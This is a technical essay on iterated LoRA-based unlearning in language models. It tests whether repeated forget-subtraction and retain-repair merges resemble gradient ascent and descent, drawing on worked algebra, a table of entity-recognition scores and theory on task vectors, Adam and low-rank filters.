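# Iterative unlearning in small steps: how far repeated forgetting and retaining updates behave like gradient ascent and descent

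## What unlearning changes, and the two kinds of update it uses

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from the start. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts the next word or word-piece (a token) well across an enormous body of text. The effect of any one document is spread across the weights, so it can't be removed by deleting a file. Possible reasons for unlearning include a person invoking the European right to erasure of personal data, a publisher objecting to the use of its books, or a developer finding that its model gives competent help with a biological weapon.

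Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data would remove that data's influence. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and judged this generally infeasible for language models, because of the scale of the training data and because outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. Researchers therefore edit the weights of the existing model, usually using two collections of text. The *forget set* holds the data whose influence, or whose associated ability, should be removed. The *retain set* holds data on which the model should behave as before. Any unwanted change in behaviour outside the forget set is a *side effect*.

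In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) train a small weight change on the unwanted material and subtract it, then train another on material worth keeping and add it, and repeat. They explain the method by analogy with gradient ascent and descent. Whether the analogy is sound matters because mathematicians know a lot about when gradient methods converge and how fast, but those results don't automatically apply to a procedure that only resembles a gradient method.

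### Two goals, two yardsticks

Removing data and removing an ability sound alike, but a method can succeed at one and fail at the other.

For data removal the yardstick is the *retrained model*, the one that training from scratch without the forget set would give. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so the comparison is between probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires the edited model to have the same distribution as the retrained one. The usual relaxation, which researchers borrowed from the theory of differential privacy, asks that for every set $R$ of possible models

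$$\Pr[\text{edited} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two models exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, no test can reliably tell an edited model from one that never saw the data.

By this standard, a model that has properly lost its forget set may still get many of the forget examples right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. The retrained model still gets the circles right because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the star because stars are rare. How much unlearning should change the model's answer on an example depends on how far the model memorised it. Memorisation can be defined as the chance of a correct answer when training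 included the example, minus the chance when training left it out. If that difference is near zero for the whole forget set, and the set also had little influence on other examples, unlearning should leave the model unchanged.

Capability removal needs a different reference, which Triantafillou and colleagues take to be a model whose training data contained no instance of the behaviour. The forget set is then only a sample of such instances, so the forgetting has to generalise beyond it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, add that for this goal the forget and retain sets are curated examples of bad and good abilities, which need not come from the training data. Few researchers can list every training document behind an ability, so most skip the reference model and measure whether the ability has dropped.

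Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the word for data removal and find other names for the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues, writing within months of them, call data removal "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the broader goal. The two proposals separate the goals slightly differently, but both rightly object to scoring one goal with the other's measures. A model that refuses every question about the forget set scores close to zero on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A model retrained without that data would often give a partly correct answer and score higher, so the lower score can be the worse result when the goal is data removal.

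The common benchmarks differ in the same way. As Yoon and colleagues read them, TOFU compares the probabilities that the edited model and a retrained one assign to correct and incorrect answers. MUSE makes this comparison with a retrained model for privacy leakage but not for memorised text or knowledge. RWKU, which tests real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, have no retrained model to compare with, so they measure suppression.

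Xie and colleagues try to remove capabilities, namely producing toxic language, recognizing people's names in text, and writing code. They have the model generate its own forget data, and they report toxicity ratings and task scores without comparing them to those of a retrained model. Their results are evidence about suppressing an ability, but don't show whether the influence of any particular training documents is gone.

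### Loss, gradient, ascent and descent

A *loss* measures how badly a model does on some data. The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

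The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, has one entry for each weight in $\theta$ and records how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase. *Gradient descent* moves the weights a little the opposite way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the size of the move. *Gradient ascent* has a plus sign in place of the minus and raises the loss. In both cases the gradient describes the loss only near the present weights. An optimiser that moves far on old information can overshoot, which is why it takes a small step, computes a fresh gradient, and steps again.

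Ordinary training is descent, so the most direct way to forget is ascent on the forget set. Qiu and colleagues treat it as a representative baseline among methods that work on the likelihood of particular texts. Used alone it does nothing to protect the model's other abilities, and the usual remedy is to put both aims into a single *combined objective*, which the optimiser then minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - w\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

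The weight $w$ sets how much forgetting counts against retaining. One descent step on this objective is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \eta w\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

that is, descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set at once, with both gradients taken at the same weights. This is a *joint* update. An *alternating* update follows one gradient, moves, and only then follows the other.

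Papers call the joint method gradient difference, or GradDiff, and write it in several ways. Lee and colleagues set $w = 1$. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) puts the weight on the retain term, which is equivalent after rescaling the learning rate. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) treats GradDiff as a special case of a template that also fits other forgetting losses. One reason to use other losses is that ascent on cross-entropy tends to be unstable, as *Stable Forgetting* (2025) notes.

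### Task vectors and adapters

The other kind of update starts from a finished piece of training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a pretrained model on some dataset (that is, train it further) and subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference is a *task vector*:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}.$$

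Adding $\tau$ to the pretrained weights reproduces the fine-tuned model. Multiplying $\tau$ by a *merge coefficient* before adding it weakens or strengthens the effect of fine-tuning. Subtracting $\tau$, called *negation*, moves the model away from the fine-tuned behavior.

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic by first fine-tuning it on highly toxic internet comments, then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss and better when lower, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training used only gradient descent on the toxic text, and the forgetting came from the subtraction afterwards.

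A full task vector is as large as the model itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, makes the weight change much cheaper to train and store. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so the product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model at no extra cost. The pair $A$, $B$ is the *adapter*, and its product $BA$ serves as a task vector for that one matrix.

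Negating an adapter has a catch. The natural thing to do with a file of learned parameters is to flip the sign of all of them, but

$$(-B)(-A) = BA,$$

and the two minus signs cancel. Take a rank-one case with $B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$ and $A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$. Their product is $\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, and it stays the same when both change sign. To reverse the correction one has to flip exactly one of the matrices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, defined the negation operator for LoRA in this way, keeping $A$ and replacing $B$ with $-B$. The same care applies to the merge coefficient: halving both matrices would shrink the correction to a quarter.

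Zhang and colleagues also tested the wrong version as a check. They trained an adapter for GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and sampled a thousand sentences from each variant of the model.

| Model | Toxic sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| With the toxic adapter added | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Both matrices flipped | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Only $B$ flipped | 0.1% | 16.67 |

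Flipping both matrices left the toxic model exactly as it was, as the algebra requires.

### One edit or many, and the analogy

Both of these experiments use *one-shot unlearning*, which makes a single edit computed from the original model. *Iterated unlearning* makes several edits and computes each one from the model that the previous edit produced. Xie and colleagues present their iterated method as a correction to earlier work with adapters. They say all of that work relied on a single subtraction, so it had limited ways to balance forgetting against retained ability.

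A *step* is one update by the optimiser. A *round* is one retain merge followed by one forget merge. Each merge contains a whole training run, so a round contains many steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their toxic adapter for ten passes over 32,464 comments in batches of 96, or roughly 3,400 steps for one subtraction. After an initial subtraction, Xie and colleagues ran one round in their main experiments on toxicity and coding, and three in the one on names.

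"Intuitively", they write, "the LoRAs act like gradient ascents/descents", and several iterations of unlearning correspond to small steps of gradient optimisation. They credit this with better forgetting and a better trade-off against the model's other abilities. They offer the analogy as an intuition and do not derive it, so the conditions under which it would be literally true are worth writing out.

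Suppose that training an adapter on the forget set, starting from weights $\theta$, produced exactly one descent step, $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$. Subtracting $\mu$ times that change would give

$$\theta + \mu\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

which is gradient ascent with learning rate $\mu\eta$. A retain adapter merged with coefficient $\lambda$ would likewise be descent with learning rate $\lambda\eta$. One round would then come close to a single step on the combined objective, with $w = \mu/\lambda$, and many rounds with small coefficients would trace out ordinary optimisation. The argument has several links, and they can break independently.

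Hu and colleagues describe the LoRA correction as an "accumulated gradient update". It accumulates thousands of gradients, each computed at a different point during training, and its low rank limits the directions it can take. The correction therefore need not resemble the gradient at the start of training.

Negation differs from gradient ascent in how it chooses a direction. Gradient ascent computes, at every step, the direction that raises the forget loss from the model's current weights. Negation first finds a change in the weights that lowers the forget loss, then subtracts that change from the starting weights, moving the model to a region where no gradient has been computed.

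Alternating the two updates may not be equivalent to optimising both objectives jointly. Joint optimisation computes both gradients at the same weights, but each alternating round trains the forget adapter only after the retain merge has changed the model. The order of the merges and how far each one moves the weights may therefore matter.

The practical appeal of "small steps" is that smaller edits might cause fewer side effects, and this is the claim that most needs measurement. Not all the edits are small. In the main experiments, the opening subtraction multiplied the forget adapter by 3 for toxicity, 4 for coding and 5 for names, and only the later merges used coefficients between 0.1 and 1. A long series of small edits can also move a model as far from its original weights as one large edit would.

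## The procedure: subtract, repair, repeat

*Reveal and Release* starts with a model, a forget set and a retain set, and all the adapter training in it is ordinary gradient descent. Xie and colleagues proceed like this:

1. Train an adapter on the forget set, starting from the original model, and subtract it. The model now does the unwanted task badly, and may do other things badly too.
2. Train a new adapter on the retain set, starting from the damaged model, and add it. This is the repair.
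3. Train a new forget adapter, starting from the repaired model, and subtract it.
4. Go back to 2, or stop.

Every round ends with 3, so the procedure always finishes on a subtraction.

Xie and colleagues get forget data for toxicity and coding by searching for instructions that elicit relevant and varied answers from the model, and they keep those answers. As in *Use Your INSTINCT* (2023), they train a small neural network to predict which instructions will score well. For entity recognition, they skip the search and prompt the original model to label the entities in each passage. They do this once, before any editing, so the later forget adapters train on answers that the current model might no longer give.

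Write $\tau_f^{(i)}$ for the weight change that the forget adapter of round $i$ encodes, and $\tau_r^{(i)}$ for the retain adapter's. After $t$ rounds the weights are

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 - \mu_0\,\tau_f^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\tau_r^{(i)} - \mu_i\,\tau_f^{(i)}\right).$$

This looks like a plain sum, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. But each term depends on the weights from which its training started. Writing $\tau_r(\theta)$ for the change that training on the retain set produces from weights $\theta$, and $\tau_f(\theta)$ likewise, one round is

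$$\theta' = \theta_{i-1} + \lambda_i\,\tau_r(\theta_{i-1}), \qquad \theta_i = \theta' - \mu_i\,\tau_f(\theta').$$

If every adapter were instead trained from the original model, the forget adapters would be nearly identical to one another, as would the retain adapters, and the procedure would reduce to a single edit. In the three-round run described below, that edit would subtract the forget adapter with a coefficient of 5.8 and add the retain adapter with a coefficient of 1.6. Any further effect of iteration must come from retraining the adapters on the changed model.

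### Choosing the coefficients

Let $s$ be the model's score on the forget set, where a high score means it still has the unwanted ability, and let $u$ be its score on the retain set, its *utility*. Xie and colleagues accept a subtraction coefficient $\mu_i$ if

$$s_i \le 0.1\,s_{i-1} \quad\text{or}\quad s_{i-1} - s_i > u_{i-1} - u_i.$$

The merge must either remove 90% of the target behaviour or reduce that behaviour by more than it reduces utility. The repair coefficient $\lambda_i$ must then restore utility to at least 95% of its previous level, so that $u_i \ge 0.95\,u_{i-1}$.

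These rules are underspecified. Each comparison uses the score "at the beginning of the current iteration" as its baseline, which is ambiguous for a repair. Almost any repair passes if the baseline is the damaged model it starts from, but the rule is stricter if the baseline is the model before the damage. The second condition on $\mu_i$ also compares a change in one score with a change in another. That makes sense for entity recognition, where both are F1 scores, but for toxicity the utility measure is perplexity, which starts at about 7 and rises as the model gets worse.

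Many coefficients can pass such tests, and Xie and colleagues found theirs by trial and error over several runs, which they list as a limitation. On the coding task, they also tried a laxer target of 60% per round instead of 90%. That run took more rounds to reach a similar balance of forgetting and utility. They take this to mean that extra rounds can make up for a poorly chosen coefficient.

### An entity-recognition run

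Xie and colleagues give the coefficients and scores after every merge, and their longest reported run is on entity recognition. They wanted LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, to stop recognising people in a passage but keep recognising organisations, concepts, locations and dates. They scored each type by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of listed entities that are correct) with recall (the share of correct entities that the model lists). The last column of the table averages F1 over the four types that the model should keep.

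| Merge | Coefficient | Person F1 | Organisation F1 | Mean F1, four kept types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.537 | 0.450 | 0.464 |
| Subtract forget adapter | −5 | 0.247 | 0.256 | 0.280 |
| Add retain adapter | +0.3 | 0.478 | 0.449 | 0.454 |
| Subtract forget adapter | −0.4 | 0.179 | 0.338 | 0.311 |
| Add retain adapter | +0.3 | 0.318 | 0.421 | 0.404 |
| Subtract forget adapter | −0.3 | 0.031 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
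| Add retain adapter | +1.0 | 0.321 | 0.541 | 0.513 |
| Subtract forget adapter | −0.1 | 0.143 | 0.524 | 0.493 |

The first subtraction removes a little over half of the Person score and 43% of the Organisation score. The first repair returns Organisation almost exactly to its starting score, but it also restores four fifths of the lost Person score, even though the retain set covers only the other four types. The second repair restores nearly half of the Person score lost in the second subtraction. In the third round, the repair reverses the whole loss, as Person F1 falls from 0.318 to 0.031 and then rises to 0.321.

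The same thing happened in another experiment on this task. Xie and colleagues subtracted a forget adapter, which left Person F1 at 0.052, and one retain adapter then raised it to 0.213. That subtraction worked much better than the first one in the main run, leaving a lower Person score and a higher average on the other types (0.411 against 0.280). They don't say which coefficient they used or why the two results differ so much, so it is hard to know how typical the main run is.

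Repairs raise the Person score again, so the result depends heavily on which merge comes last. Person F1 is above 0.3 after each of the three repairs and below 0.25 after each of the four subtractions. Stopping one merge earlier would have given a model with excellent scores on the kept types but a Person score of 0.321, about 60% of the original. Two merges before the end, the model hardly recognises people but has also lost more than half its ability on the kept types.

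The run looks good because of its final subtraction, which lowers Person F1 by 0.178 and F1 on the other types by only 0.021 on average. That is more than eight points of forgetting for each point of utility lost, compared with between 1.4 and 2.1 for the three earlier subtractions. The final subtraction had the smallest coefficient, which fits the idea that small edits cause less collateral damage. But it also followed the only full-strength repair, so we can't tell from this run which change helped.

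The merge rules also explain little of the path. Only one of the four subtractions, the one with coefficient −0.3, cut Person F1 by 90%. The other three pass because they removed more Person score than average utility. The second repair fails the stricter reading of the repair rule because it restored the kept types to only 89% of their level before the preceding subtraction.

The large swings in Person F1 don't fit the gradient analogy well. With small steps on a combined objective, we would expect Person F1 to drift down while the other scores roughly held. Instead, it falls by 0.29, rises by 0.23, falls by 0.30, and keeps alternating to the end, with each merge undoing much of the previous one.

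### Why the first coefficient was so large

A coefficient of 5 doesn't necessarily mean a large edit, because the edit's size also depends on the size of the adapter, which Xie and colleagues don't report. The scores suggest that the first forget adapter was weak. Subtracting it with a coefficient of 5 lowered Person F1 by 0.290, while subtracting the second with a coefficient of only 0.4 lowered it by 0.299, about thirteen times the effect per unit of coefficient. The effect per unit kept growing in the next two merges.

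One possible reason lies in the self-generated data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) proves that if a model trains on answers sampled from its own distribution, the expected gradient at the start of training is zero. Take a model that answers "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise. A "yes" in the training data pushes its preference for "yes" up with force $1-p$, and a "no" pushes it down with force $p$. Since "yes" turns up with probability $p$, the average push is

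$$p(1-p) - (1-p)\,p = 0.$$

When a model already predicts the data at exactly the right rates, training on that data teaches it nothing on average. An adapter would fit only the sampling noise, and it might need a large coefficient to have any effect. After the first subtraction, the model's predictions no longer match its old answers, so the next forget adapter has a real difference to learn from, and a coefficient of 0.4 is enough.

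This is a guess, though it fits the numbers. The theorem holds only if answers are drawn at random, sampling and training use the same prompt, and the loss doesn't reweight answers by length. It fails if the model's most likely answer is taken each time. The entity-recognition set-up probably meets these conditions only roughly. Differences in how long or how hard each adapter was trained could also produce the pattern. If the guess is right, the first edit is an especially poor match for a gradient ascent step, because the expected gradient it is supposed to imitate would be close to zero.

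### Repair as teaching

Organisation F1 rose from 0.450 to 0.524, Location from 0.475 to 0.516 and Concept from 0.212 to 0.230, while Date fell from 0.717 to 0.701. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment on another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Location F1 rose from 0.217 to 0.357. The retain adapters must have taught the model something about the task, because a repair that only preserved existing abilities could not have produced these gains.

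That is unsurprising given the data. The entity task builds on *UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to list the entities and their types in 50,000 passages from a large public collection of text. After cleaning, 45,889 examples remained. LLaMA, Meta's earlier model, scored close to zero on entity recognition before training on these labels. Afterwards, its seven-billion-weight version averaged an F1 of 41.7% across 43 datasets, compared with 34.9% for ChatGPT. A model learns a lot from such examples in a short time, including ChatGPT's conventions, such as what it labels a "concept" and where it marks the start and end of a name.

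That complicates the comparison with the original model. If a retain adapter adds new skill while the subtractions destroy old skill, the two effects can cancel in the F1 score, so the final score could be close to the starting one despite real damage. A fairer reference would be the original model after the same retain training but no subtraction, which Xie and colleagues don't report. That model would probably score higher on the kept types than the one they started from, so the damage from forgetting would look larger than it does in their table.

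The Person score also needs careful interpretation. The test prompt asks for a list in an exact format, or an empty list if the passage mentions nobody. A model that had merely learned to return the empty list would score about as badly on F1 as one that could no longer tell people from other entities.

### How single-subtraction methods handle the damage

Plain adapter negation has no repair stage. Zhang and colleagues keep the merge coefficient between 0 and 1 and tune it on validation data. They applied this method to Alpaca-LoRA, a LLaMA model with an adapter for following instructions. They trained that adapter further on toxic examples and subtracted only the resulting change. A coefficient of 0.4 reduced the share of toxic answers to toxic instructions from 20% to 6%. The coefficient is the only control, so raising it to forget more also subtracts more of whatever else the adapter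 encodes.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, try to make the subtraction itself less damaging. They point out that a model needs fluency and some grasp of narrative to make up a convincing falsehood, so an adapter that learns to produce falsehoods also learns useful skills. Their method, Ext-Sub (for "extraction before subtraction"), therefore trains two adapters, an "expert" on normal instructions and answers and an "anti-expert" on untruthful or toxic answers. It then tries to isolate the bad part of the anti-expert and subtracts only that part.

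Hu, Li and colleagues separate general ability from deficiency row by row in the adapters' weight matrices. For each row $v^+$ of the expert and the matching row $v^-$ of the anti-expert, they add the two rows after scaling each to length one. The sum points halfway between the two rows, and they treat that direction as general ability. They then project $v^-$ onto it, treat the projection as general and the remainder as the deficiency, and subtract $\lambda$ times the remainder from $v^+$.

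A small case shows what this does. Let $v^+ = (1, 0)$ and $v^- = (0, 2)$. The halfway direction is $(1, 1)$, the projection of $v^-$ onto it is $(1, 1)$, and the remainder is $(-1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the new row is

$$(1, 0) - (-1, 1) = (2, -1),$$

where plain subtraction would give $(1, -2)$. Ext-Sub removes less of the anti-expert and also makes the expert's own direction stronger. Yet the two rows in this example are at right angles and have nothing in common, and the method still files part of the anti-expert under general ability. Xie and colleagues found Ext-Sub unstable on all their tasks and suspected that general knowledge can't be captured by adding two opposed adapters. The geometry gives some support to that suspicion.

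Even so, Ext-Sub worked better than plain subtraction in its designers' own experiments on LLaMA-7B. Plain subtraction began to produce repetitive, broken text once its coefficient passed 0.6, while Ext-Sub stayed fluent at 2. The expert gave toxic responses to 12.5% of test instructions, compared with 10% for plain subtraction at its best setting and 6% for Ext-Sub.

Hu, Li and colleagues also removed two faults in sequence, untruthfulness and toxicity. The order makes no difference with plain subtraction of ready-made adapters. It does with Ext-Sub, because the second extraction uses the expert that the first has already changed. Toxic responses came to 7% in one order and 5% in the other, a gap of only four responses in a test of 200 instructions. The order matters for a similar reason in *Reveal and Release*, where each edit also depends on the edits before it. However, Ext-Sub only recomputes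 a projection between fixed adapters, while Xie and colleagues train a new adapter every time on data that reflects what the last edit broke.

A later method, *MAAT* (2026), performs ascent and subtraction in separate phases. It first runs gradient ascent on the forget examples. It then scores the directions in the adapter most tied to the forget set and subtracts a multiple of the change they carry.

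## When a learned weight change equals a gradient step

A learned weight change exactly equals a gradient step when training consists of one step of plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. The task vector is then $\tau = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, and any merge coefficient only rescales the learning rate of the descent or ascent step.

Now take a retain change and a forget change that both start from $\theta$, trained with learning rates $\eta_r$ and $\eta_f$. Merging them with opposite signs gives

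$$\theta + \lambda\tau_r - \mu\tau_f = \theta - \lambda\eta_r\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \mu\eta_f\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

This is one descent step on the combined objective, with learning rate $\lambda\eta_r$ and forget weight $w = \mu\eta_f/(\lambda\eta_r)$. The learning rates of the two training runs therefore affect the balance between forgetting and retaining as much as the merge coefficients do. In *Reveal and Release*, the forget change starts from weights that the retain merge has already moved, which adds a separate error.

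In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on eight image tasks. They used two learning rates, one ten times the other, for the same number of steps. The higher rate gave task vectors (the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights) five to seven times as long. With a single gradient step at each rate, the ratio would have been exactly ten.

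The lengths of the changes affect the direction of a merge as well as its size. Suppose we add two perpendicular changes with equal coefficients, and one is six times as long as the other. The merged change then points almost entirely along the longer one, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the longer and 0.16 to the shorter, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### Training for more than one step

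Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, work out how the equality fails as training gets longer. They fine-tune one base model separately on several tasks and scale the sum of the task vectors by a single positive coefficient $\alpha$. They compare the result with joint training, which runs gradient descent on the sum of the task losses with learning rate $\alpha\eta$. Their theorem counts training in epochs, or passes through the data, but it assumes full-batch descent with a fixed learning rate, so each epoch is one step.

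The two models are identical after the first epoch. After that they differ by an amount of order $\eta^2$, and two steps are enough to see why. Let $g_t$ and $H_t$ be the gradient and Hessian of task $t$ at the starting weights, and let $G$ be the sum of all the $g_t$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

- When task $t$ trains alone, its first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_t$. That changes its gradient to about $g_t - \eta H_t g_t$, so the two steps together come to $-2\eta g_t + \eta^2 H_t g_t$.
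- In joint training, the first step moves the weights by $-\alpha\eta G$, and the gradient of task $t$ becomes about $g_t - \alpha\eta H_t G$.

Summing over the tasks, both procedures contain the same first-order term, $-2\alpha\eta G$. It cancels in the difference, which leaves

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{joint}} \approx \alpha\eta^2 \sum_t H_t\,(g_t - \alpha G).$$

The bracket measures how far the solo path of task $t$ has separated from the joint path. The Hessian converts that difference in position into a difference in gradient. If a task's loss had no curvature along the separation, its gradient would be the same at both positions and the task would add nothing to the gap. Zhou and colleagues state the theorem with the opposite sign and without the factor $\alpha$, but their appendix proof gives the form above.

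With $k$ steps, similar terms accumulate from every earlier step, and the bound on the gap grows with $k(k-1)/2$. So $\eta k$, not just the learning rate $\eta$, has to be small compared with the inverse of the curvature. The bound holds for feed-forward networks, which don't include the transformers behind language models. It also multiplies limits on the size of every layer, so it could be enormous for a deep network. It gives the rate at which the gap can grow, but not a usable estimate of the gap's size.

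The theorem covers sums with positive coefficients, but after one step the exact formula also holds for negative ones. After several steps, subtracting the learned weight change no longer gives the same result as gradient ascent.

### Evidence from image models

Zhou and colleagues also tested the idea on seven image-classification datasets. They measured each epoch's share of the total gradient norm during fine-tuning. The first epoch had the largest share, though its lead was smaller on RESISC45 (aerial photographs) and DTD (textures). They then compared directions and found that the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

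*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, describes the second result more cautiously. It compares the first epoch's change with the total change so far. Their cosine similarity is above 0.8 at epoch 2 and stays above 0.6 through epoch 10. A similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, at which the total change has a larger component perpendicular to the first epoch's direction than along it.

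Both comparisons use the first epoch as their reference. In ordinary fine-tuning, an epoch already contains many small steps, so these figures show that later training continues in roughly the same direction as the first epoch. They don't establish how closely the first epoch itself follows the gradient at the starting weights.

In a third experiment, merging models fine-tuned for one epoch worked about as well as merging models trained to convergence. The researchers attribute this to early task vectors being closer to true gradients. But if that closeness were what makes merging work, the one-epoch models should have done better than the converged ones, not about the same. The researchers also discuss another possible reason: networks behave more linearly near their pretrained weights, so separate changes interfere less. None of these experiments subtracted task vectors.

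### Long runs, mini-batches and Adam

A toy loss with two weights makes the effect of a long run visible. Let

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\left(x^2 + 0.01\,y^2\right),$$

and start at $(1, 1)$, where the gradient is $(1, 0.01)$. The loss is steep in $x$ and nearly flat in $y$. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 produces these total changes:

| Steps | Change in $x$ | Change in $y$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
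| 1 | −0.100 | −0.001 | 100 |
| 100 | −1.000 | −0.095 | 10.5 |
| 3,400 | −1.000 | −0.967 | 1.03 |

The first step points along the gradient. By step 100, the weights have converged along the steep direction but are still moving along the flat one. After 3,400 steps, about as many as Zhang and colleagues used for their toxic adapter, the change points almost straight at the minimum, about 43 degrees away from the gradient. Multiplying the change by a small merge coefficient shortens it without changing its direction, so a small edit is not necessarily a gradient step.

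Training on mini-batches, which are small portions of the data, affects this equivalence less by itself. If $N$ equal batches cover the dataset once and the weights barely change during the pass, the mini-batch gradients add up to $N$ times the full gradient. The pass then amounts to a single full-batch step with learning rate $N\eta$. This approximation becomes less accurate when $N\eta$ is large enough for curvature to matter, or when a run stops before it has used all the data.

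Adam, a common optimiser for language models, breaks the equality at the first step. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step each average holds one value, so the result is $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is 1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient. The task vector therefore keeps the sign of each entry in the gradient but loses its size. In the toy example, Adam would move $x$ and $y$ by equal amounts even though their gradients differ by a factor of 100.

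Crisostomi lists mini-batch training with momentum, Adam and AdamW as open cases because they break the cancellations that the proof relies on. He expects the same broad pattern in these cases, with early training dominating and the gap growing gradually with curvature. The image experiments are consistent with that, but no theorem covers the optimisers that people use.

### The slice of the gradient that an adapter follows

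An adapter departs from the gradient even with one full-batch step and no Adam. Recall that LoRA writes a weight matrix as $W = W_0 + BA$, with $B$ starting at zero and $A$ starting at random values. Let $G$ now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix $W$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two small matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G = 0.$$

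The second is zero because $B$ is zero. So the first step leaves $A$ alone and sets $B = -\eta\,G A^{\top}$, and the weight matrix changes by

$$\Delta W = BA = -\eta\,G A^{\top} A.$$

Full fine-tuning would have changed it by $-\eta G$. The extra factor $A^{\top}A$ is a filter: it keeps only the part of each row of $G$ that lies in the space spanned by the rows of $A$, and may stretch what it keeps. Take $A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ and

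$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G A^{\top} A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 30 & -10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows of the gradient $G$ have the same length. The first is perpendicular to $A$ and becomes zero in the adapter's weight change, while the second is parallel to $A$ and becomes ten times larger.

A random low-rank filter discards nearly all of the gradient. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, a random space of 8 dimensions keeps on average 8/4,096 of the gradient's squared length. The cosine similarity between the filtered and the full gradient is then about $\sqrt{8/4096} \approx 0.04$, so the two are almost perpendicular. A small enough filtered step still lowers the loss when added and raises it when subtracted, because its overlap with the gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $GA^{\top}$, which can't be negative. But it changes the loss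 much less than a full gradient step of the same length would.

Several researchers have described LoRA this way in order to improve it. *GoRA* (2025) applies the idea to a variant that never updates $A$, so the formula holds at every step and the adapter accumulates successive gradients through one fixed filter. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for ordinary LoRA. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) points out that with a random start, the quality of the approximation depends on whether the filter happens to preserve the important directions. It recommends matching the adapter to gradient directions that persist over many steps, because the first gradient may not represent them.

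Ordinary LoRA can find better directions as it trains. Once $B$ is no longer zero, $A$ also receives a gradient, and its second step adds roughly $\eta^2 A G^{\top} G$, which turns the rows of $A$ towards the strongest directions in $G$. But this takes many steps, and by then the weight change no longer matches a step along the initial gradient, for the reasons above. An adapter trained for a few steps still follows that gradient accurately, but captures only a tiny part of it.

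For an iterated procedure there is one more consequence. If each new adapter starts from its own random matrix, the retain and forget changes pass through different filters. After one step each, the merge gives

$$-\eta\left(\lambda\,G_r A_r^{\top}A_r - \mu\,G_f A_f^{\top}A_f\right),$$

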